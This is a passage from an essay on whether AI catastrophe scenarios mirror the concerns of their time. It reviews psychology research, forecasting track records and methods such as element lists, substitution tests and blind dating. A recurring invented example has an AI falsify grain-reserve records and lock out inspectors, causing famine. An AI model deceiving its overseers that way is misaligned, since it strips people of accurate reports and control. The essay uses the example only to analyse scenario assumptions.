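- the questions meant to check that people felt the distance did not test what participants had actually read.

The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment, both of which found an effect of time.

Several of these objections are fair, but they explain too little of the result to support the defenders' case. In the time experiment, 21.5 per cent of participants could not say when the activities were supposed to happen, but excluding them left the effect at 0.08. Allowing for pleasantness raised it only to 0.12. The results did not appear to vary between languages, although individuals reading in a second language may still have had trouble. Calderon and colleagues did check the sense of distance with people from the other experiments, not with those whose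 answers they were trying to explain. Still, those people felt that next year was much further away than tomorrow, with a difference of 0.98.

The defenders' best argument is the experiment by Sánchez and colleagues, who made sure participants had the right date in mind and gave them time to imagine it. They found an effect more than three times as large as the one in the larger experiment. But the plausible range was 0.10 to 0.46 in their experiment and 0.003 to 0.16 in the larger one, so a true effect of a little over 0.1 would fit both.

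A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it mainly proposes that psychologists stop sorting theories into successes and failures and instead revise them openly as evidence accumulates. That is sensible advice, but anyone using construal level theory now to explain AI scenarios still has to decide how much it can explain. An effect of 0.1 accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's scores.

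### Students, door locks and next year

Taking part in these experiments is very different from writing an AI catastrophe scenario. Participants in the 2026 study were under 22 on average, and the large majority of the laboratories rewarded them with course credit. They chose between ready-made descriptions of acts such as brushing their teeth, and typically finished the whole survey, which included several other sets of questions, in about eight minutes. The *AI 2027* team drew on many tabletop exercises and readers' comments. That much work might remove a slight tendency towards abstraction, or it might hide the tendency under deliberately added details.

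The time spans studied are also far too short to predict how people think about 2060. Most of the experiments on time in the 2015 meta-analysis compared dates no more than a year apart, and only a handful had a gap of about ten years. Within a year, the effect grew by about 0.001 standard deviations for each extra day between the two dates. Soderberg and colleagues left longer gaps out of this estimate because they had too little data on them. At the same rate, a thirty-year gap would produce an absurdly large effect of 11 standard deviations.

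*An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation* (McCarthy et al., 2018) reports an experiment with a ten-year gap, but into the past. The researchers gave 1,069 people a list of a student's character traits that included either "warm" or "cold". Some read that the person was a current student, others that the person had been a student ten years earlier. The theory predicts that this one word should affect the whole impression more when the person is more distant in time. The increase was small, at 0.10, and not clearly different from zero. The ten-year gap therefore did not have a large effect here, though forming an impression of a stranger is not much like forecasting.

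Distance in years may be the wrong measure. *Climate Change From a Distance*, which applies the theory to climate change, defines psychological distance as something a person perceives. By that definition, a catastrophe in 2060 might feel close to someone who works on AI every day and remote to a newspaper reader. The theory would then predict that experts imagine it more concretely than the public does, whatever the date.

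### Does writing about the distant future become vaguer?

Studies of written language come closer to scenarios, because they examine what people wrote for their own purposes. They usually rely on lists in which volunteers have rated thousands of words for concreteness, with "tank" scoring high and "deterrence" low. A program then averages the ratings of the words in a text.

Snefjella and Kuperman (2015), in *Concreteness and Psychological Distance in Natural Language Use*, analyzed millions of social media messages. People used more abstract words when writing about cities further away, times further in the past or future, and people less close to them. Abstractness increased more steeply at some distances than at others.

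Bhatia and Walasek (2016) reported a similar pattern in *Event Construal and Temporal Distance in Natural Language*. Twitter messages that mentioned near-future dates used more concrete words than those that mentioned later dates. In *New York Times* articles about American presidential elections from 1987 to 2007, the language became more concrete as each election approached and more abstract again afterwards.

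These results support the theory better than the experiments do, but part of them has a simpler explanation. Four years before an election, reporters don't know the candidates or where they will be speaking, so they have fewer concrete things to write about than they do a month before. Lack of information can't explain why the language became more abstract after the election, when reporters knew more than ever. But by then many articles probably mentioned the election only as background to something else. Experiments remove such differences by randomly assigning people to different distances, and in them the effect nearly disappears.

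We also can't judge whether a scenario belongs to its decade by how concrete it is. "Sword" and "drone" are both concrete, but only "drone" dates a text to the twenty-first century. Some abstract words are just as tied to a period. The highly abstract term "cybernation" places a text in the 1960s almost as precisely as a date would. Even if writing about the distant future becomes more abstract, it could still be full of its own period's ideas.

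### Recent events

Other psychological mechanisms lead to more specific predictions than construal level theory does. One is availability, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If it affects scenario authors, they should borrow from the latest disaster and stop as the memory fades.

In a well-known 1991 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding so many examples was hard. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated this experiment and 11 others with a large, nationally representative sample. This was the only one that failed to replicate.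 A 2018 meta-analysis nevertheless found an average effect of about 0.4 for experiments of this kind, even after correcting for missing studies. The large replication probably deserves more weight, because a similar correction still left the estimate too high for construal level theory.

Those experiments test whether the feeling of ease influences people. For AI scenarios, it matters more whether a recent event has too much influence, and the evidence on that question is better. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, examined flood insurance purchases across the United States. Purchases jumped in the year after a flood and then gradually fell back to their old level, although the long-run risk had hardly changed. They rose by about a third as much in places that stayed dry but shared television stations with a flooded area, so news coverage alone was apparently enough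 to make people buy insurance.

People take buying insurance more seriously than filling in a form, so this is good evidence about ordinary households. Availability also fits the public's fear of nuclear war, which rose and fell with the news while the weapons remained. It fits expert scenarios less well, since AI companies' concern about engineered pandemics outlasted the COVID-19 emergency, and climate change left little trace in the best-known AI scenarios. Availability therefore explains which scenarios the public notices better than it explains what experts put in them.

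### Expecting people to stay the same

People's predictions of their own feelings and tastes are also subject to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future preferences will resemble one's present ones. The term does not refer to projecting anxieties onto AI. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would get it just after lunch, when they would not be hungry. In this group, 42 per cent of those who were hungry while choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who were not.

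Projection bias would lead authors to assume that people in 2040 will be as frightened of AI, or as complacent about it, as they are themselves. Jedlička's complaint that scenarios of gradual disempowerment take current social attitudes for granted describes this sort of error. But hunger changes within hours, and the workers were predicting their own wishes, so applying the result to forecasts of a whole society's attitudes is a large extrapolation.

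*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, the change people remembered was greater than the change others predicted. In one part of the study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

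The main weakness of this research is that most of it compares one group's predictions with another group's memories. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, the predictions may be more accurate than they look. The researchers checked the reports of personality change against a separate survey that tested its participants twice, about ten years apart, and found no sign of much exaggeration. They had no such check for most of the values and preferences.

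This is the only one of the mechanisms with direct evidence about a period as long as a decade, and it concerns values, about which scenarios often have to make assumptions. It would cause authors to underestimate how much people's attitudes to AI will change. *AI 2027* made the opposite error, predicting too much growth in public concern, though a single forecast can't test the mechanism. People may find it easier to predict change in others than in themselves, especially authors who have changed their own minds about AI and expect the public to follow.

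### What psychology predicts about AI scenarios

Construal level theory gives little reason to expect scenarios set further in the future to be more or less tied to their author's decade. The best experiments suggest that distance in time makes people think slightly more abstractly, if at all. An author's purpose probably matters far more. Bostrom's paperclip story illustrates an argument, so it has almost no period detail. *AI 2027* is full of such detail because its authors wanted to make predictions that others could check.

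Hanson may still be right that people use the distant future to display their values, but his claim needs evidence about what authors gain from their scenarios, which experiments on door locks can't provide. The experiments also can't show that an expert's threat model is a product of its time, because an expert can describe the same failure mechanism in either abstract or concrete language.

Research on recent events suggests that the public will probably pay more attention to whichever AI scenario resembles the latest disaster, but only for a limited time. This evidence is stronger than the evidence from research on personal change, because it comes from real decisions about a real hazard. The research on personal change suggests that authors may assume too readily that people's values will stay as they are. Readers can reasonably suspect this mistake in a scenario, but they shouldn't assume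 in advance that a particular author has made it.

An experiment on scenario authors would be more informative. Researchers could ask AI experts to describe a catastrophe either two or forty years away, with the date assigned at random, and have people who don't know the purpose count the details that belong to the present. They would need about 410 experts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Davis experiment. For an effect as small as the 2026 result for time, they would need nearly 5,000, which is probably more people than have ever written a serious AI catastrophe scenario. Asking each expert to write about both dates would reduce the number, but the experts might guess the purpose after the first scenario.

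## How to detect assumptions borrowed from the present

A research team can take apart a scenario written in 1960 and test the pieces, even though nobody can find out what its author would have written in another decade. Military planners have done something similar. Around 1990, researchers at RAND sought an alternative to the US Army's long-range planning, which extended current trends up to 30 years ahead. The end of the Cold War then made trends a poor guide even to the near future.

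In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues proposed starting from the assumptions behind an existing plan. They call an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if something plausible could make it false within the planning period. Few organisations write such assumptions down. RAND's later book on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

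Authors of AI scenarios can forget their assumptions too. A team could look for them as follows:

1. List the scenario's elements, and mark which ones come with a reason.
2. Move the scenario to another decade or country, and see which steps of its argument fail.
3. Find out whether each element is older than the worry it resembles.
4. Ask readers to guess the dates of a larger set of scenarios, with and without the names that might give them away.

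### The element list

The list covers every actor, technology, institution, date and remedy in the scenario. For each one, the team records whether the text gives a reason to expect it at the scenario's date. The reason has to be in the text and not just in the coder's head, and "it exists now" doesn't count unless the author explains why it should last. It also helps to record what depends on each element. Part of the list for the invented grain scenario, set in 2031, would look like this:

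| Element | Kind | Reason given? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system runs the reserve | Technology | No | The whole story |
| Port authority | Actor | No | Nothing, since a ministry would do as well |
| One reserve feeds three countries | Institution | No | The famine |
| The AI controls the gates (implied) | Technology | No | Locking out the inspectors |
| 2031 | Date | No | Nothing |
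| UN inspectorate | Remedy | No | Nothing that leads to the famine |

No author can justify every detail, so a missing reason is not in itself a mistake. The elements to examine are those the story needs but does not justify. Here they include the single reserve and the AI's control of the gates, which the scenario never mentions. The scenario gives no reason for the port authority either, but the story does not depend on it.

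### The substitution test

In the substitution test, the team keeps the AI and its abilities the same and moves everything else to another decade or country. It then checks each step of the causal argument and notes which ones fail. Dewar and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, in which planners invent a plausible world where one of their assumptions has proved false.

Suppose the team moves the grain scenario to 1975. The AI can still falsify the stock figures, but a guard with a key lets the inspectors in, and they find the shortage. Now suppose the team moves it to a country where hundreds of merchants store their own grain. The AI can falsify its records and lock the inspectors out, but one empty store doesn't cause a famine. The failure mechanism stays the same in both versions, since the AI still edits the records instead of moving grain. But the famine requires a machine that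 controls access and a region that relies on a single reserve. Both conditions may be realistic in 2031, but the author has to argue for them.

A failed step doesn't prove that the author borrowed it from the present. David Parnas's argument against missile defence depends on having no time for repairs, so it fails if the team moves it to the telephone network, which engineers can repair after a fault. But Parnas had good reason to expect that condition to last, because missile defence would leave no time for repairs in any decade. Feigenbaum and McCorduck didn't have good reason to expect the condition behind their warning about Japan to last. Their warning fails if the team moves it from 1983 to 1995, by which time Japan's economy had slumped.

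The result also depends on where the team moves the scenario. A sceptic could pick a destination where the argument is bound to fail, and an admirer could pick one where nothing important changes. The team can prevent this by drawing destinations at random from a list agreed on beforehand.

### The source test

The source test compares the date when an element first appeared with the date when the worry it resembles became prominent. If the element came first, the worry can't have produced it, though it may have made it popular. The date of the worry should come from a source other than the scenarios, such as opinion polls or newspaper counts. Researchers also need to know the period's vocabulary, or they may miss a fear, as Fast and Horvitz missed the automation scare.

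| Element | Early example | Worry it resembles | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines displace humanity | Butler, 1863 | Automation, around 1960 | The element |
| A lone attacker releases an engineered plague | Frank Herbert's novel, 1982 | COVID-19, 2020 | The element |
| Japan uses AI to dominate industry | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Japanese competition, by the early 1980s | The worry |
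| A chatbot helps novices to make a biological weapon | Amodei's testimony, 2023 | Chatbots, from late 2022 | The worry |

A finding that an element of a scenario appeared before the matching worry is more secure than a finding that the worry came first. Further searching can only push the element's date back, so the first finding will stand, but a forgotten magazine story containing the element could overturn the second. Even if the worry did come first, it may not have caused the scenario, because new evidence may have prompted both.

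The answer can also depend on how the team describes the element. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes that Greek and Roman stories included automata and sculptures that came to life. So if the team describes the element in Čapek's play as "artificial beings", it is about two thousand years older than the Russian Revolution. If the team describes it as "factory-made workers who overthrow their makers", the play may be the earliest example, and it came three years after the revolution. Almost any idea looks ancient if described vaguely enough, so the team should write its descriptions before it starts searching.

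Language models trained only on old text might help with the search. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one whose training text stops in that year. The model assigns lower probability to the wording of descriptions of events after 1913 than to that of earlier ones. If it assigned a high probability to a description of machine takeover, that would suggest the idea was already familiar by 1913. Researchers would still have to find the idea in an actual text from the time, since common words alone could make the probability high.

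### Blind dating

The list and the first two tests rely heavily on judgement. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can "prove" in the short term that a planning method works. In blind dating, the team removes all dates, titles and authors' names from a set of scenarios and asks readers which period each one comes from. Its advantage is that it produces a score, which may differ from what the team expects.

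In this invented example, a team collects 40 scenarios, ten from each of four periods: up to 1969, 1970 to 1999, 2000 to 2021, and 2022 to 2026. One panel reads the full texts and agrees on an answer for each. Another panel reads the same texts with the names of technologies and countries masked, so that "missile" becomes "[technology]" and "China" becomes "[country]". Nobody reads both versions, because a reader might remember the unmasked one.

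A panel that guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right each time:

- Expected number correct: 40 × ¼ = 10
- Standard deviation: √(40 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 2.7

| Version | Correct | Standard deviations above chance | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 22 of 40 | 4.4 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Names masked | 13 of 40 | 1.1 | About 18 per cent |

The first panel could clearly tell the periods apart, but the second did little better than guessing. Masking removed part of the setting and left the failure mechanism in place. In Wiener's war game, for example, the second panel would still read that a machine sacrifices its own side to win on points, but not that it controls missiles. If failure mechanisms revealed the period, the second panel should also have scored about 22. Most of the clues must therefore have been in the masked names, which belong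 to the setting. This result would support the weak form of the claim about AI scenarios, that a decade supplies only the details of a danger.

Forty scenarios are too few to show that failure mechanisms contain no clues. A score of 13 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate between 20 and 48 per cent. The team would need about 160 scenarios to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 35 per cent.

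The second panel might also do badly because masking made the texts hard to follow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that language models predicted cuts in companies' credit ratings less well from masked texts, partly because the masking changed how the models interpreted the remaining words. The team can check for this by asking readers to write down why the machine does harm. If they get this right but still can't date the scenario, confusion about the text doesn't explain their failure to date it.

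The team could also replace names instead of blanking them out, as *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes for financial texts. This allows a stricter test, such as putting chatbots and China into a scenario from 1962. If readers then date the scenario to the 2020s, they are relying on the names.

Old-fashioned prose can cause the opposite error. In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, Kumar and Lease (2012) used a program to estimate the dates of short stories published between 1798 and 2008 from their ordinary vocabulary, with some success. The style of a masked scenario might therefore reveal its period, and the team would wrongly conclude that the failure mechanism had revealed it. Rewriting every scenario in the same plain modern English would reduce this risk, as long as someone checks that the argument has not changed.

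As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a blind dating test of AI catastrophe scenarios, although the methods exist. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey, traces research on estimating a document's date from its text back to at least 2005. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem, using computers to analyse how fiction portrays AI and robots. The closest thing to blind dating is an experiment in *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) that asked language models to guess when novels first appeared. It mainly shows what can go wrong when a machine does the reading.

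### Choosing and coding the scenarios

To prevent hindsight matching, the team should publish its list of each period's worries, its definition of a scenario and its instructions to coders before anyone reads the texts. Different people should compile the worries and code the scenarios.

Several coders should work separately, because even simple categories are hard to apply. When three people sorted LessWrong posts by kind of risk, any two agreed on only about 80 per cent of the posts, and random choices would have matched on about half. It is probably harder to judge whether an author has given a reason for an assumption. If coders often disagree about an element, the team should report the disagreement instead of settling it by a vote.

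The team also needs a control set of scenarios on other subjects, such as epidemics, famines or asteroid impacts, from the same four periods, because all writing reflects its time to some extent. If readers in the invented example also dated 22 of 40 epidemic scenarios correctly, AI scenarios would be no more tied to their period than other predictions of disaster. The results would support critics who single out AI only if readers dated AI scenarios correctly more often than the controls.

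Forgotten scenarios are the hardest to collect but may be the most informative. Some scenarios may have become famous because they suited the worries of their time, so a sample of only famous ones could make the genre look more tied to its period than it is. Others may have stayed famous because they still make sense decades later, which could bias the sample the other way. The team can test the selection explanation by comparing famous scenarios with forgotten ones. If the famous scenarios of the 1980s match that decade's worries much better than the forgotten ones do, the public probably chose the scenarios that suited its mood.

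In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show one way to find such texts. They wanted to test how well language models can write like people from the years 1831 to 1930, so they needed books that the models had not memorised. They picked books at random from a large digital library, rejected well-known authors, and then added books from neglected perspectives, such as those by women and those published in Bombay and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they blanked out obscure names in 16 of their 187 texts and asked four models to restore them. The models failed in all 240 attempts.

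A team studying AI scenarios could do the same with old magazines, conference papers and newspapers, for example by reading every tenth issue and keeping every scenario that meets its definition. This would still miss ideas that nobody printed and magazines that no library kept.

### Language models as coders

Language models could process thousands of old magazine stories that no panel has time to read, but their training data already includes the famous ones. Chang and colleagues first measured how much GPT-4 had memorised of 571 works of fiction by having it fill in a character's name in short passages that contained no other names. One of the researchers tried the same task without looking anything up and got none right. They then had GPT-4 estimate each book's year of publication from a 250-word passage. Its average error was 14.5 years for the tenth of the books with the lowest memorisation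 scores, and only 0.6 years for the tenth with the highest. It had probably identified many of the famous books and reproduced memorised dates. Science fiction and fantasy were among the categories with the highest scores, so the problem is worse for AI scenarios.

Masking doesn't reliably prevent a model from recognising a text. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) found that models named the book and author of 63.8 per cent of English passages, and of 33.6 per cent when the researchers hid the character's name. In the invented example, a model that recognised the masked scenarios would still date them correctly, and the team would wrongly conclude that failure mechanisms reveal the period.

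Newer models can recognise who wrote a text even if they have never seen it before. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the main text of 34 research papers published after its training ended, and it named one of the authors for 76 per cent of them. When they gave it only keywords and asked who worked on the topic, it named an author for 12 per cent. A model that recognises who wrote an obscure scenario can estimate its date from the writer's career.

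Rewriting a text does little to hide a famous author from the model. Opus 5.5 was tested on 34 stories by writers it said it knew very well. It identified the writer of 32 stories in their original form, and of 27.5 on average after an AI had rewritten them. A model's own account of whom it knows is a good guide to whom it will identify. When Opus 5.5 said it did not know a writer at all, it identified that person in fewer than 2 per cent of texts. A team can therefore ask the model about each author beforehand and use it only for texts by authors it says it doesn't know.

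Telling a model to behave as if it were 1960 is not enough, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. A more drastic remedy is to train a model that knows few facts. The models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) learned from text with most of the names removed, and did little better than chance on factual questions. They might be good at labelling the assumptions in catastrophe scenarios if they can follow a complicated argument.

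A model's memory can also distort the element list. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short descriptions of ordinary people who shared their names with celebrities. When a description contradicted the celebrity's biography, all three models followed the text. But when it didn't mention an occupation, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for people with made-up names. Similarly, a model might credit Good's 1965 paper with a reason that he gave only in another work.

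Wang and Song eliminated the effect by masking the name or by adding a one-sentence reminder that the person was not the celebrity. Promising the model a bonus for specific answers strengthened the effect. The instructions for an element list should therefore make clear that "no reason given" is an acceptable answer.

Even if a model has memorised nothing about the texts, a team that tries several models and prompts can reach false conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even with the best models, the labels led to wrong conclusions about roughly 31 per cent of hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could find an effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed.

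Today's models are better, but Baumann and colleagues found that even highly accurate models could produce wrong conclusions. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance. In their tests, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. Human readers are therefore safer for a set of 40 scenarios. Language models would be more useful for searching archives for forgotten scenarios, because people can check the results.

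## How to correct a scenario that is tied to the present

Once a team has found an assumption that an author borrowed from the present, the team has to decide what to replace it with. Energy planners and intelligence analysts have more experience with this than AI researchers do. The dates described in many of their old scenarios have passed, so reviewers can compare those scenarios with what happened.

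### Twelve sets of British energy scenarios

*Reflecting on Scenarios* (McDowall, Trutnevyte and colleagues, 2014), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, examined twelve sets of national energy scenarios published between 1978 and 2002. Government departments produced most of them, and universities, campaigners and an independent commission produced the others. Few of the scenarios were meant as predictions, so the reviewers checked whether the real outcome fell within the range the scenarios covered, rather than whether any single one came true. The outcome often fell outside that range.

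*Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, reports that past energy scenarios "mirrored the biggest concerns at that time". After the oil crises of the 1970s, authors varied economic growth and fuel prices. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, some added futures without nuclear power. From 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, every scenario exercise referred to climate change.

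Two of the biggest influences on British energy in the 1980s and 1990s were the privatisation of gas and electricity and the decline of heavy industry. None of the scenarios from those years included privatisation, and they barely mentioned the industrial decline. All twelve exercises assumed steady economic growth, so none allowed for a recession like that of 2008. In the early ones, power stations also went on burning coal, because experts thought gas was too valuable to burn for electricity. Trutnevyte and colleagues call the rise of gas an "unexpected known", a possibility that everyone knew about but had ruled out.

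Later authors also missed large changes. According to the Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research centre, renewable energy in the UK has grown more than tenfold since 2002, a larger increase than in most scenarios.

The two reviews cover the same twelve exercises, so they count as one piece of evidence. The reviewers chose exercises that had influenced policy, and obscure ones may have been less conventional. The reviewers' view of which changes mattered most relies on hindsight, but anyone can check whether energy demand stayed within the published range.

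### The US intelligence reports

In 1997, the US National Intelligence Council began publishing *Global Trends*, a series of reports that look 15 to 20 years ahead. Before writing the fifth, it asked academics to review the first four. Its *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarises their criticisms. The reports got the direction of change right ("China up, Russia down") but tended to underestimate its speed. They said too little about crises and assumed that the United States would remain at the centre of world politics. That assumption is a clear case of present-centred framing, since American power was at its height when the series began.

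The reports had a similar fault in their treatment of terrorism. One edition from before September 2001 warned of attacks on American military and diplomatic facilities abroad but did not mention al-Qaeda or an attack on American soil (The Washington Times, 2012). The political scientist Michael Horowitz told the newspaper that the authors had described a trend people already recognised in the 1990s and had lacked the imagination to go beyond it.

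### Forecasts over 25 years

Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock doubted that anyone could forecast that far ahead much better than chance. In a 2012 article quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they wrote that most experts barely beat chance even five years ahead.

Tetlock's later results, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), are more encouraging. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes. By 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers, and 9 of the 40 border changes had happened.

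The researchers used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90 per cent to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Questions | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
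| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.13 |

The last column is a demanding standard because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. Experts on nuclear weapons beat both that standard and the non-experts, while experts on borders did no better than non-experts. Errors also grew faster with distance for borders. Between 5 and 25 years ahead, the average score worsened by about 0.10 for borders, compared with 0.04 for nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, compared countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years with those that did not. Specialists gave the higher probability to the right country about 97 per cent of the time, and generalists about 89 per cent.

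Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had few participants, that only three countries changed their nuclear status, and that they deliberately picked subjects that change slowly. Some elements of an AI scenario also change slowly, such as which states exist and which have nuclear weapons. But the results give no reason for confidence about which company will lead in AI 25 years from now.

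### Varying the setting in a grid

To build a grid, the writer lists the elements a scenario depends on, gives each one several values and works through the combinations, keeping the failure mechanism fixed. In the invented grain scenario, the famine depends on the AI's control of the gates and on the region's reliance on one reserve. The grid below includes a case that the earlier substitutions left out, in which many merchants store grain but all use copies of the same AI.

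| Who stores the grain? | The AI controls the gates | A guard has a key |
|---|---|---|
| One reserve | Famine | Inspectors find the shortage |
| Many merchants with different systems | One empty store | One empty store, soon found |
| Many merchants with copies of one system | Famine | Inspectors find the shortage if they visit enough stores |

Dividing the grain among many owners does not help if every store runs the same system, because all the copies may falsify their records in the same way. The original story focuses on the single reserve, but a single software supplier could do as much damage.

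The energy reviews describe one case where this method succeeded and one where it failed. In 1982, researchers at the University of Birmingham modelled the British energy system with and without nuclear power. Britain never gave up nuclear power, but the "no nuclear" case was the only scenario of its time that showed gas playing a growing role. Ruling out one familiar option had drawn attention to another that experts had dismissed.

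In 1995 the Department of Trade and Industry combined three rates of economic growth with two oil prices to make six scenarios, which it expected to cover the likely range of energy demand. It built its scenarios the same way in 2000. Demand still ended up outside the range, because neither growth nor oil prices captured what was changing.

A grid therefore protects a team against choosing the wrong value for an element, but not against leaving the element out. Trutnevyte and colleagues advise authors to include changes in who runs an industry, policies that fail, and options that experts consider unlikely. An AI team could add a row in which governments nationalise the leading companies, or one in which investors stop paying for data centres. It can't add many rows, though, because five elements with three values each already give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Teams usually write up only a few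 combinations, chosen to differ as much as possible.

### How much of the risk one story covers

A team that has described several settings can estimate how much each adds to the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose a vivid setting, such as a race between two named companies, has a 10% chance of occurring, and catastrophe follows in 20% of the cases where it does. All other settings together have a 90% chance of occurring, and catastrophe follows in 5% of those cases.

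- Catastrophe in the vivid setting: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- Catastrophe in any other setting: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- Total: 0.02 + 0.045 = 0.065

The vivid story accounts for about 31 per cent of the risk (0.02 ÷ 0.065). If a critic proved that the race could never happen, the risk would fall only from 6.5 to 5 per cent, because one of the other settings would have to occur instead. A treaty that made the race perfectly safe but changed nothing else would lower the risk from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent.

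Readers easily overlook the other 69 per cent because of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. A combination can never be more likely, because whenever A and B both happen, A happens. In a well-known demonstration reported in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

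McDowall and colleagues cite a warning that detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are. Each detail makes a story easier to picture but also gives it another way to be wrong. If a scenario contains five independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In the race example, the full story has a probability of 0.02 and the bare claim that AI will cause a catastrophe has a probability of 0.065, so it is a mistake to find the story more believable than the claim.

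The calculation depends most on the chance of catastrophe in settings nobody has described, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the famous story would cover 69 per cent of the risk. The team therefore needs to work through at least some of the other settings before it can say whether the famous story is a distraction.

### Working backwards from the catastrophe

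Most scenarios start from the present and move forwards, which encourages authors to extend whatever is already happening. A team can instead start from the catastrophe and ask what must be true for it to occur. For a famine in the grain scenario's three countries, the conditions would include:

1. Far less food is available than people need.
2. The people responsible find out too late to make up the shortage.
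3. No other food arrives in time.

The team then looks for different ways each condition could be met. Falsified records would meet the second, but so would an AI that forecasts harvests too optimistically, or officials who ignore a correct warning. The exercise also helps the team compare remedies. A guaranteed supply of emergency imports would block the third condition whatever the AI had done, whereas a UN inspectorate would help only with the second.

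There is little evidence on how well working backwards from an imagined future works. The closest case in the energy reviews is a pair of scenarios that Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, produced around 1979. The group started from a future in which Britain used much less energy and described how the country might get there. Many people thought the result extreme, but it came closer to the actual path of energy demand than the government's 1979 forecast. The group was partly lucky, since it had expected energy saving and renewables to reduce demand, but some of the reduction came from the decline of heavy industry and the 2008 recession. A team that works backwards will also miss any condition that none of its members thinks of.

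### Historical base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. No one has a base rate for AI takeover, but there are base rates for many parts of a scenario's setting, such as how long treaties or public agencies last. If one in four shared grain reserves closes in any ten-year period, and that rate stays constant, the chance that today's reserve will still exist in thirty years is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. An author who sets the grain scenario in 2056 should therefore explain why the reserve has survived.

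Base rates are hard to beat. In the larger project from which Tetlock and colleagues took their data, experts struggled to outdo them when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions over one to five years. It is difficult, though, to choose which cases to compare. About 12 per cent of the countries that the researchers considered plausible candidates became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. If they had counted all 200 or so countries, the figure would have been below 2 per cent. Base rates also fail when the underlying conditions change, as they did for renewable energy.

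### Reviewers from elsewhere

Reviewers from other countries and disciplines may notice assumptions that the authors share. The energy reviews support this indirectly, since no single organisation covered as wide a range of futures as all of them did together, and each tended to vary different things. The forecasting study suggests that a team would lose nothing by including people from other fields on questions about borders, where experts had no advantage, but that replacing the specialists on nuclear weapons would have made the forecasts worse.

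Discussion can also make a group's ideas more alike. The British government's single forecast of 1978 provoked several rival scenarios. The government updated its forecast the next year to take account of them, but the new version covered a much narrower range than the rivals had. A team could reduce this effect by asking reviewers to write their own short scenarios before seeing the draft, and by publishing the disagreements that remain.

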